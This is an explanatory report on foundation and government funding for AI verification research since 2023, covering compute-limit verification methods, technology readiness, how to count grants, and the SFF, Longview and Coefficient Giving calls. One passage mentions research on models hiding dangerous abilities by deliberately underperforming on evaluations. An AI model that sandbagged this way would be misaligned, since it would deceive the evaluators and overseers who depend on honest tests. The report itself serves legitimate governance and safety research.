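# Philanthropic and government funding for AI verification research since 2023

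## What verification research is and how to count money for it

AI verification means methods that let an outside party check what a company or state claims about how it trains or uses AI. A developer might claim that it ran certain safety tests before releasing a model, or that a data centre only answers users' queries and trains nothing new. The field is young. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 on verifying the most advanced AI, whereas nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods. Foundations and governments have funded the work since 2023, but the total depends heavily on what one counts as verification and as funding.

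### Why a limit on training is hard to check

Some rules for AI already depend on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. If two rival states agreed to limit the computation used to train any one model, they would want more than self-reported figures.

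Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose the limit is 2 million chip-days, which is what 20,000 chips can do in 100 days. A state declares a training run of 1.5 million chip-days in a data centre with 50,000 chips, which could do 5 million chip-days in the same period. The declared run is legal, but it leaves 3.5 million chip-days unaccounted for, enough for a secret run well over the limit.

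The other state can see very little of this from outside. Satellite pictures show a building and its cooling equipment. Electricity use shows that the machines are busy, but Ansari notes that AI training cannot be distinguished from, for example, a climate simulation by power readings alone. Testing the inspected state's public AI products would not help, because they do not include a secret model. Inspectors could read the logs on site, but an operator can forge logs. To test them properly, inspectors would want the training code, the data and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which are what a rival would most like to steal.

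*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an earlier verification dispute, in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley thinks AI makes this tradeoff worse, since better analysis of monitoring data catches more cheating but also reveals more secrets.

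Baker and colleagues split the problem into four checks:

- the declared work really happened as declared;
- that work complies with the rule;
- the declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale;
- there are no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will pick the weakest check, so the whole arrangement is roughly as good as its weakest part. The third check deals with the missing 3.5 million chip-days. Hidden data centres are a different problem and get less attention. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they concentrate on monitoring known sites. Yet they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computation. Most of the methods below are for sites that inspectors already know about.

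### Three families of methods

Some verification methods work on the chip or right around it. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a change to AI chips, or to the software running on them, that makes their use easier to verify or restrict. The simplest is a location check, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A licence restricts the chip's use through a digital certificate that an authority has to renew. Without renewal, the chip slows down or stops. In the treaty example, a licence could allow only a set number of operations.

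The most ambitious design in this family is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which pairs an AI chip with a programmable checking processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All instructions and data to and from the chip pass through that processor, so it can count the chip's operations and sign a record of them. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

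Baker and colleagues are wary of relying on security features inside the AI chip. Lone researchers on small budgets have broken such features in leading companies' products, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip is released. A separate processor reduces some of these risks, so Baker and colleagues group FlexHEG with monitoring devices outside the chip. For counting money, it makes more sense to group FlexHEG with chips, because its enclosure and processor have to fit closely around a chip.

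Another family of methods is proofs of training, which are evidence that a model came from a stated training process. Training is a long series of small adjustments to the weights, so a checker can repeat parts of it. In proof-of-learning, which Ansari describes, the developer saves the weights at intervals and notes which data it used in between. The checker picks a few intervals, starts from the saved weights, repeats the training steps and sees whether it arrives at the next saved set. For use by regulators, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that the chips also record a hash of each saved set. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, so the developer cannot alter the saved weights later without being detected.

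The checker in that scheme still needs access to the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need, because it proves mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for training on this scale and suggested doing the checking on a computer cluster that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to pass the spot checks with a forged record of training it never did, and that a checker would need further tests to catch this.

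Outside monitoring checks the data centre around the chips and leaves the chips themselves unchanged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway built on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. The gateway sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It hashes everything that passes and sends the inspector only the hashes, over a fibre that the operator can monitor to make sure nothing else leaks out. It also rewrites the packet headers and evens out the packet timing, because an operator could otherwise use either to smuggle out messages.

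Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must hand over the matching data to a secure facility. Trusted machines there re-run the work to check whether it matches what the operator declared. This is called recomputation. Its main appeal is that the number of challenges needed depends on the fraction of records that are false and not on the total amount of traffic, so a huge data centre needs no more challenges than a small one. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector challenges *k* of them, the chance of hitting at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges give a 96% chance of hitting at least one. If one in a hundred is false, about 320 challenges give the same chance.

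An AI computation can come out slightly differently each time it runs, and an operator could hide information in those differences. A gateway at the edge can't detect a secret run as it happens, but Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop its results from leaving. Taps between the machines inside would monitor the work more directly, but Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, expects them to need a phased introduction. Power sensors could help account for the missing chip-days, because chips that drew far more electricity than the declared work needs were also running something else. It is unclear how reliable this would be, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings raise a false alarm about training.

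The boundaries between these families are somewhat arbitrary. A proof of training may involve re-running work, as recomputation does, but it concerns the history of one model, while recomputation samples all the logged work of a data centre. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the field into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Baker and colleagues also propose that states use whistleblowers, interviews with staff and their own intelligence agencies. A treaty might rely heavily on these methods, but they need little new technology, so there is little for a technical research grant to fund.

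### From a paper to a working installation

Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a scale of nine technology readiness levels (TRL). Level 1 is a bare concept. At levels 5 to 6, a prototype works in a relevant environment, and at level 9, the technology has been proven in operation. Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four bands of this scale, using the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

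| TRL | Ansari's label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculative | Several governments jointly unlocking each large training run with cryptographic keys |
| 2–3 | Requires R&D | FlexHEG; counting operations on the chip; proofs of training |
| 4–6 | Near-term | Location checks by software; chip registries |
| 7–9 | Currently deployable | Physical inspection; coarse power monitoring |

The mechanisms that a treaty on training would most need sit near the top of that table, among the least mature.

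The words "prototype" and "pilot" are less precise than the scale. Research, in the narrow sense, ends in a paper, such as Cankaya and colleagues' detailed specification of the gateway. A prototype has been built and works at least once, usually on its makers' own bench. A pilot runs the prototype on real equipment in conditions closer to actual use. The hardware engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test installation on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team (people whose job is to break the system) controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

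One rack is far smaller than the data centres of 100,000 chips or more that Cankaya and colleagues have in mind. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe a full scheme that would need special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can run confidential checks. They think this is possible within a few years if states make a serious effort. But the expert estimates for hardware-based checks between states in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

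Part of that disagreement may be about what counts as a "relevant environment". For most machines it means heat, dust and careless users, but for verification it also has to include an operator who is trying to cheat, possibly with a state's resources. Ansari gives the example of software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power and network use. Its 95% accuracy was measured in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. A method can therefore look quite mature on the scale before anyone has tested it against cheating.

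### How to count the money

Each sum needs two labels, one of which describes its purpose. Dedicated money comes from a call or grant whose stated purpose is AI verification. Partial money comes from a broader programme in which only some projects concern verification. Enabling money pays for general tools, such as hardware security or zero-knowledge proofs, that verification could later use. The label depends on the purpose of the call if the funder ran a request for proposals (RFP), which is a public call that names the work the funder wants and invites applications. For a one-off grant, it depends on the purpose the funder gave.

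The other label is the stage the money has reached. Announced money is what a funder says it will spend, awarded money is what it has assigned to named recipients, and paid money is what it has transferred. These amounts can differ widely for innocent reasons, such as a funder getting too few good applications or paying in instalments as a team reaches its milestones.

An invented programme shows how far apart the answers can be. A government agency announces £50 million for trustworthy computing, with AI verification as one theme among several. After a year the books look like this:

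| | Announced | Awarded | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | £50m | £20m | £8m |
| AI verification projects | no separate figure | £2.5m | £1m |
| General hardware-security projects | no separate figure | £4m | £1.5m |
| Everything else | no separate figure | £13.5m | £5.5m |

Under the counting rule, this programme is partial money. Of the £50 million announced, verification projects have won £2.5 million and received £1 million. It is therefore accurate to describe it either as a £50 million programme that funds AI verification or as one that has paid verification researchers £1 million. The £4 million for hardware security is enabling money and stays on its own line. If the agency had published no breakdown, the £50 million would be a ceiling and the share for verification would be listed as unknown, which is better than a guess. Adding the figures across a row would double-count,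 because the £8 million is part of the £20 million, which is part of the £50 million.

Double counting also happens when one funder gives through another. Suppose a donor gives £5 million to a grant-making charity, which awards £4 million of it to a university laboratory, which in turn passes £1 million to a firm that builds the device. If each accurately announces the sum it gave, the announcements total £10 million, though the donor gave only £5 million. It is safest to count the money once, at its source, and to use the later awards only to see which methods it funded. When a charity pools gifts from many donors and outsiders can't trace them, it is easier to count the charity's awards and leave out the gifts. Joint funding calls can also be double counted, because each partner may announce the full amount.

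Some funding comes as compute credits, which are vouchers for time on a cloud company's machines. A company that donates £1 million of credits at list price has probably given up much less than £1 million, and the laboratory can't pay an engineer with them. Their usefulness depends on the research method. Credits are nearly as good as cash for a team working on proofs of training, which needs a lot of computing and might have spent cash on it anyway. They are much less useful to a team building network taps, because it has to open the racks and attach devices to the cables, which cloud customers normally can't do.

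Credits, loaned equipment and staff time therefore belong on a separate line for in-kind support, at the value the giver states and outside the cash total. Leaving them out would understate what the research costs. For example, the red team on Lucid's racks is a cost of that test, even if none of it appears in Lucid's accounts.

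## Private grants for chip-based verification

Two private funders have issued calls dedicated to chip-based verification. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for a few wealthy donors to make, ran a 2024 grant round solely for FlexHEG. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, issued a call in 2025 that covered FlexHEG and several narrower devices.

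### The 2024 call for FlexHEG prototypes

The 2024 round grew out of two documents from the same year. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted that a concentrated research effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The longer *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed an addition to AI chips that rival states could all trust, because its design would be fully open source and would resist tampering even by a state. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's call, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), had a final deadline of 6 October 2024 and an estimated budget of $1–4 million.

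The fund wanted chips that could check their own computations against an agreed rule. The rule might cap the number of operations in a training run, or require a licence for any computation above a certain size. It is not yet clear which rules will make sense in future, so the fund also wanted a secure way to load new ones without changing the hardware. The chip would send nothing back unless its owner had reviewed it. The fund argued that chips that enforced rules this way would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and human inspectors, all of which make rival states nervous.

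Besides FlexHEG's checking processor and tamper-resistant enclosure, the device needs a separate power source to keep the tamper sensors working if someone unplugs the machine. Applicants could work on one piece or on the whole device. The fund also invited paper designs, attempts to find weaknesses in existing designs, and challenges to the assumptions behind FlexHEG.

Most of the components were at readiness levels 2 to 4, and the fund wanted to raise them to 6 or 7 and to see documented prototypes within 12 months. Ansari's rating of FlexHEG at levels 2 to 3 in 2026 suggests that this schedule was too ambitious, although Ansari rated the complete design rather than the components the fund was targeting.

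The fund might offer a bonus to teams that finished early. By default, recipients had to publish their designs and code under open licences, except where publication might help an attacker, as with some tamper-evident parts. Companies had to be from the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia to apply. This restriction is somewhat at odds with the aim of a device that all sides trust. Chinese officials would probably trust FlexHEG more if Chinese engineers had helped to build it, or had at least tried to break its security.

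### Who received the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published results for the round total $4.1 million, slightly above its estimate. That is about a fifth of the size of the fund's main round that year, which covered many other causes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to give $2.7 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, was to give $1 million, and the biotech entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

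| Recipient | Type | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | Company | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | Company | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | Company | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | University | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
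| TamperSec | Company | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute (two thirds) and University of Massachusetts Amherst (one third) | Universities | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | Non-profit | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
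| **Total** | | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** | **$4,099,000** |

Companies got $3.03 million, or 74% of the total. Universities got $1.02 million, or 25%, and the two non-profits shared the remaining 1%. Counting Mila as a university, since it works closely with them, would hardly change these shares.

The funding was also concentrated, with Earendil and Amodo together receiving 63% of the round. Earendil received the most, $1.34 million across two projects. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended only $6,000 for Amodo.

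Tallinn funded only companies, FLI funded only universities and non-profits, and Borgeson contributed to all nine grants. The split between Tallinn and FLI may have a legal reason, since American charities face extra requirements when they fund a business. FLI's own accounts may also include its $1 million, in which case adding the two figures would count the money twice.

These sums count as awarded because each has a named recipient, but the fund may not have paid them all. It warned that some grants might fall through if they were too difficult or slow to arrange. In November 2026 its full list still showed all nine at the same amounts, but that list also records recommendations rather than payments.

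Seven of the nine grants list their purpose as "general support". They still count as dedicated money because of the call they came from, and the fund required applicants to specify what they would deliver and by when. A typical deliverable was a working prototype with a video demonstration and all the schematics. Only the name of the round beside Oregon State University's entry shows that its $271,000 was related to AI chips.

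### How the fund set the amounts

The fund divides its money using the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Several evaluators, called recommenders, judge the applications, and software turns their judgements into grant amounts. Tallinn developed the method with Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and two others, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. The FlexHEG round had four recommenders: Matthew Gray, Richard Mallah and two who stayed anonymous.

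Each recommender estimates the marginal utility of money to each project, meaning how much good the next dollar would do. The first dollars usually do the most good, because they pay for something essential like the lead engineer. Later dollars do less, and beyond some amount more money is useless. In the simplest version, the recommender picks two numbers for each project: the value *a* of the first dollar, and the sum *b* at which further money has no value. If the value falls in a straight line between them, then once the project has received *x* dollars, its next dollar is worth

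*a* × (1 − *x*/*b*).

The recommenders discuss and revise these curves. Meanwhile, each funder draws similar curves showing how much they want each recommender to direct the next dollar. The software then hands out the budget in small portions of, say, $1,000. Each portion goes to the recommender the funder currently values most, then to the project that recommender currently values most, which lowers both curves a little. At the end, the funders can adjust the results by hand.

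Suppose, as an invented example, that a funder has $400,000 and trusts four recommenders equally, so each directs $100,000. There are two applications. The first is to build a secure processor. All four recommenders value its first dollar at 6, with the value of additional dollars falling to zero at $600,000. The second is for a new kind of tamper-proof enclosure. One recommender, Ada, values its first dollar at 10, with the value of additional dollars falling to zero at $200,000. The other three think the enclosure is worthless.

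| Handed out so far | Enclosure has | Its next dollar, to Ada | Processor has | Its next dollar, to all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 10 | $0 | 6 |
| $200,000 | $50,000 | 7.5 | $150,000 | 4.5 |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | 5 | $300,000 | 3 |

At every step Ada values the enclosure's next dollar more than the processor's, so all of Ada's $100,000 goes to the enclosure. A majority vote would have given the enclosure nothing. If the money were instead spent according to the average of the four recommenders' curves, the enclosure's first dollar would be worth only 2.5. The processor would get the first $350,000 before the value of its next dollar fell to 2.5, and the enclosure would end up with about $22,000.

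Ada can't get more money for the enclosure by exaggerating, because doubling all of Ada's scores wouldn't change the order of preference, and the size of Ada's share depends on how much the funder trusts Ada. But Ada can leave the others to fund the processor, despite liking it, because they will fund it anyway.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund openly says that its process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes. This is a sensible way to fund a field in which nobody knows which design will work, because committees that need agreement tend to choose safe projects. The risk is that the enthusiast is wrong. The other recommenders can't veto a grant, though they can publicly object to it, and none did in the FlexHEG round. An award therefore shows that at least one recommender thought highly of the project, but not that all four did.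 The method may also explain the odd grants of $22,000 and $29,000, which look more like the last portions of a budget than the cost of a hardware project.

### The fund's other verification grants

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the fund also set up an Initiative Committee in 2024 that makes grants outside its rounds, without waiting for applications. That year the committee put some of Tallinn's money into FlexHEG prototyping. The table shows those grants and the grants from later rounds that concern, or probably concern, verification.

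| Year | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Saturn Data | $500,000 | Prototyping FlexHEGs |
| 2024 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $200,000 | FlexHEG prototyping |
| 2024 | Jacob Lagerros | $100,000 (listed twice) | FlexHEG prototyping |
| 2025 | Ulyssean | $186,000 | General support |
| 2026 | TamperSec | $598,000 | Hardware security for AI verification and protection of model weights |
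| 2026 | Ulyssean | $338,000 | AI verification and security tools |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the grant to Lagerros twice with identical details. This could be two grants or a clerical error, so the committee's total is either $800,000 or $900,000. Adding the FlexHEG round brings the 2024 total to $4.9–5.0 million, more than 70% of which came from Tallinn.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended nothing on that scale for verification since. In 2025 it recommended a total of $34.33 million, but none of the grants in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) had verification as its stated purpose. The grant to Ulyssean comes closest, because a year later the fund described Ulyssean as working on verification and security tools.

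Ulyssean's 2025 grant also shows how the S-Process treats a project with a few strong supporters. That round had three panels of recommenders, plus a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's scores. The panel that specialised in AI's effects on freedom recommended the whole $186,000, while the other two panels and the simulated recommender recommended nothing.

This is one of the few grants that the fund has probably paid, at least in large part. Ulyssean won $170,000 of it as an early grant before the round finished. By the time of the announcement, the fund had paid nearly all of the early grants that did not depend on matching donations.

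In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a second donor. He was to supply $570,000 of the $936,000 for TamperSec and Ulyssean. Both grants also cover other security work, so at most $936,000 could count as dedicated to verification. TamperSec is the only company from the FlexHEG round that appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists for 2025 or 2026. The fund ran themed rounds again in 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

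The 2026 list also includes $1.17 million for Trustless TEE. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's operator. Judging by its name, the project is probably developing technology that would enable verification, but the fund lists the grant only as general support. Excluding this grant, the fund's recommendations for FlexHEG and verification from 2024 to 2026 total about $5.8 million, or $6.0 million with Ulyssean's 2025 grant.

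### Longview's call for devices that fit existing chips

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2–10 million and was due to close on 6 June 2025. It covered five kinds of work:

- designs and prototypes of hardware-enabled mechanisms;
- tamper-resistant enclosures that fit around existing chips;
- attempts to break new and existing security mechanisms;
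- a focused research organisation (FRO) to build FlexHEGs;
- workshops and conferences.

Longview wanted mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years. It therefore preferred firmware updates and add-ons for Nvidia's leading chips to mechanisms that would need a new chip design. Proposals also had to work on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips without slowing or heating the chips too much.

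One priority was a location check that could place a chip to within about 100–500 kilometres. An early prototype existed, but its replies came from the server's ordinary processor, which the operator controls, so the operator could falsify them. Longview suggested that the Nvidia chip could sign the reply itself. It also hoped for faster replies, for example in under 5 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond reply only proves that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server that sent the challenge, so reaching the intended precision would probably take several servers in different places. The immediate use would be export control, but the same check could be used under a treaty to detect that chips had moved far from a declared site.

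Another priority was a secure bandwidth limiter, which caps how fast data can leave a machine. A leading model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, and a thief copying 500 gigabytes at 100 kilobytes a second would need 58 days. Longview mainly wanted to prevent such thefts, but limiting bandwidth can also help verification. Thousands of chips constantly exchange data during a large training run, so chips with slow connections are of little use for that kind of training. The call counts as dedicated funding because Longview said its purpose was AI verification, but some of the devices it sought would be worth building without any treaty.

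Longview also sought prototypes of offline licences, and sensors that estimate what a chip is doing from its power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions. Such sensors can sit outside the chip, so part of the money could go to monitoring that isn't built into the chip.

Longview left open whether the enclosures should seal a single chip, a circuit board, a tray or a whole rack. Whatever the size, coolant has to get in and technicians have to be able to replace broken parts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had wanted tampering to disable the chip, but Longview was also willing to fund seals that only show an inspector afterwards that someone has broken in.

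The testers could be a dedicated team, a few vetted teams in a closed competition, or anyone who entered an open one. Longview was especially interested in hardware flaws that software updates can't repair, because the manufacturer can fix them only in its next generation of chips. It gave less attention to backdoors, secret ways into a chip that its maker builds in. Longview acknowledged that backdoors could be a serious obstacle to trust but offered to fund only surveys and position papers on them, which leaves a notable gap if China is to trust security features in American chips.

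FlexHEG was only one of the call's five items. Longview considered giving a new FRO $2–10 million in seed money to produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years. The whole call had the same range, so one well-funded organisation could have used the entire budget. The timetable was slower than that of the *flex HEGs memo*, although a working device is harder to produce than a convincing prototype.

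The 2024 round backed a general architecture, while most of Longview's call was about narrower devices. A general architecture could enforce rules that nobody has written yet, but it takes far more engineering and would probably need chipmakers to cooperate. Narrower devices could be ready sooner and work with chips already in data centres, but each does only one job.

The invented state has 50,000 chips and 3.5 million chip-days unaccounted for. A location check could confirm that the chips are somewhere in the declared region, but not what they did there. A FlexHEG could count their operations. A bandwidth limiter could make a large secret run impractical, though it could not count operations.

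The funders also disagreed about location checks and inspections. The Survival and Flourishing Fund presented FlexHEG partly as a way to avoid them, while Longview made location checks a priority and suggested that inspections and tamper-proof cameras could support its devices.

### Which adversaries the hardware could stop

Longview Philanthropy borrowed a classification of adversaries from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues. Minimal adversaries, such as typical companies, are not looking for ways to break the rules. Covert adversaries will break them but worry a lot about detection. Overt adversaries, such as rival states, may break them openly and care little about detection.

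Longview thinks that minimal adversaries can be checked without special hardware, and that the hardware probably can't stop overt ones. That leaves covert adversaries, who might be deterred by a good chance of being detected. On this view, the devices can be breakable as long as they make tampering less attractive than the alternatives, with some help from inspections and the threat of diplomatic trouble.

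The 2024 call set a similar standard in practice, although its requirement that chips resist attacks by states sounds stricter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepted that a state could break into some chips, but wanted attacks to be too expensive to repeat on the tens of thousands of chips that a leading training run needs.

Large numbers help with detection too. If each attempt to tamper with a chip has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being detected, a state that tampers with 10,000 chips has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, of avoiding detection altogether. This assumes that the attempts are independent. The calculation would not apply if a single software flaw let the state into every chip at once, which is a good reason to spend some of the money on people who look for such flaws.

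A treaty partner is harder to place in this classification. Longview gives rival states as an example of overt adversaries, but a state that signed an AI treaty and then cheated would probably try to hide the cheating, at least at first. It would be a covert adversary until it felt strong enough to leave the treaty. The hardware might not prevent such a breakout, but it could give the other side some warning.

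### Longview's awards

Longview invited applicants to start with an expression of interest of up to 300 words. It aimed to reply within a month and to decide on full applications within three months of receiving them. On that schedule, it would have made most decisions by about the end of 2025. The call's page lists no recipients or award amounts, so the $2–10 million is only an announced range and can't be included in a total of awarded money.

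Any awards from Longview's hardware call would also need to be checked against Tallinn's other grants for double counting, because he is one of Longview's donors. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.22 million of his money as general support for Longview. Most of that probably paid for Longview's staff and running costs, but some could have gone into the hardware call.

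## General grants that pay for policy studies and individual researchers

Tallinn's $1.22 million for Longview was general support, which an organisation can spend as it sees fit. Grants of this kind also pay for a lot of verification research. Many of the people who study how to check compliance with an AI treaty work at think tanks and research institutes, which pay them from a general budget. Others apply to broad calls for work on AI governance, where they compete with proposals on liability law and training courses. In both cases, the grants usually don't have "verification" in their titles.

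### Coefficient Giving's two calls

The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly directs the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, covered six subjects, from law to relations between states. A verification study was clearly eligible, although verification was not a named subject. The examples under "technical AI governance" included compute governance, which means governing AI through the chips it needs, and "privacy-preserving transparency mechanisms", which would fairly describe a zero-knowledge proof or a gateway that shows an inspector only hashes.

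The call had no stated budget. First grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so one grant could total up to $4 million, nearly as much as the entire 2024 FlexHEG round.

The terms favoured papers over prototypes. Coefficient Giving preferred researchers at established institutions and wanted other funders to take on projects under $200,000 a year. An earlier version of the call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, said that grants to projects inside companies would be "somewhat rare", whereas most of the FlexHEG round had gone to companies. It also limited general support to non-profits. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy raised its bar for funding because it had more strong applications than its staff could handle.

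Coefficient Giving expects its spending on AI governance to grow in 2026, and its staff now spend more time looking for neglected problems themselves. That might suit verification, which has few established applicants. It would also make the money harder to trace, because the funder would not publish a call describing what it wanted.

The other call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) on technical AI safety, was much larger, with about $40 million planned over five months in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Its 21 research areas did not include verification or compute governance, and it referred governance proposals to the smaller call. The omission makes sense because the call was about whether AI systems do what their developers intended, whereas verification checks that developers have kept their promises.

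One of the 21 areas overlaps slightly with verification. Open Philanthropy wanted tests of whether a model can hide dangerous abilities, for example by deliberately doing badly on evaluations. A treaty inspector testing a model would need to rule that out. Grants in that area could count as enabling funding, but describing the $40 million as funding for verification would be wrong.

Neither call's page names the recipients. The grants that other sources mention come close to verification without quite reaching it:

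- Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop* lists $50,532 from Open Philanthropy for a workshop on compute governance. The grant dates from 2022, before the period covered here, and the wiki marks the entry as having failed a source check.
- IST, the Institute for Security and Technology, launched a project on AI chip export controls with Open Philanthropy's support. This grant has a clear purpose, but the purpose is better enforcement by American agencies.
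- A researcher who works on zero-knowledge proofs of training reports, in Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, about $60,000 from Coefficient Giving's career programme, "though not for this project".

The career grant illustrates the counting problem. It does not count as funding dedicated to verification, even though it helped keep someone in the field, which may matter more to verification than another paper would.

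### Who paid for the main policy studies

Four long studies describe how one state could check another's AI development. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published the earliest, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Scher and Thiergart wrote the next, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. The other two, both from 2025, are by Baker and colleagues, led from the research organisation RAND, and by Harack and colleagues, led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

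| Study | Published | Authors | Funder credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | January 2024 | 3 | None in the online summary |
| Scher and Thiergart (MIRI) | November 2024 | 2 | None |
| Baker and colleagues (RAND) | July 2025 | 5 | Not established |
| Harack and colleagues (Oxford) | 2025 | 27 | None |

Neither study names a donor in its acknowledgements, although Scher and Thiergart thank 36 people and Harack and colleagues thank even their copy editors and typesetter. Donors may still have supported the work, but probably none paid for either study in particular. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) attributes the MIRI study to the institute's own Technical Governance Team, so the money probably came from MIRI's general budget.

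Open Philanthropy may well have paid for the CNAS study *Secure, Governable Chips*, but the evidence is indirect. CNAS thanks Open Philanthropy for its "generous support" in the acknowledgements of another report, on global computing power, but a think tank can have different donors for different reports. Open Philanthropy also listed *Secure, Governable Chips* among its examples of research that a governance grant could fund, but the list describes eligible work, not work it had funded. CNAS (2024) announced the study as a collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, so at least two budgets may have shared the cost.

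The Oxford study is even harder to attribute to particular funders. Its 27 authors list 24 affiliations, and three of the authors also worked on the other studies: Onni Aarne on the CNAS study, Aaron Scher on the MIRI study and Miles Brundage on the RAND study. Other institutes were probably paying some of the authors, so even a complete list of the Oxford initiative's donors would not account for the study's full cost.

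These studies seem to have influenced where the dedicated money went. Aarne later co-wrote the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, which helped prompt the Survival and Flourishing Fund's hardware round, and Longview took its classification of adversaries from the CNAS study. CNAS had also suggested that academic and commercial laboratories could develop tamper-proof enclosures, which funders later sought in both hardware calls.

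CNAS, however, expected chip companies to pay for and do most of the research, in return for promises from the US government about future access to export markets. This would have cost taxpayers nothing directly. Philanthropists have instead been funding the smaller part of the work that CNAS thought outsiders could do. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed research funding as an unsolved problem, and named government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the American defence research agency DARPA as possible sources.

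### Smaller calls with similar wording

Three other funders have run calls that might turn up in a keyword search for verification funding. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* covered security technologies for AI, and Foresight followed it in 2026 with another call, *II. Coordination and accountability*. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) was titled "AI Agent Verification and Evaluation". Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran a call on trustworthy AI, summarised in the listing *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*.

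| Call | Deadline | Money | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute, security | Quarterly | Grants of $10,000 to over $300,000 | Finding software flaws, cryptography, decentralised computing |
| AI Safety Fund | 31 January 2025 | Up to $500,000 per project | Identity, oversight and testing of AI agents |
| Schmidt Sciences | 17 May 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million, per project | Misalignment, measurement, oversight of very capable AI |
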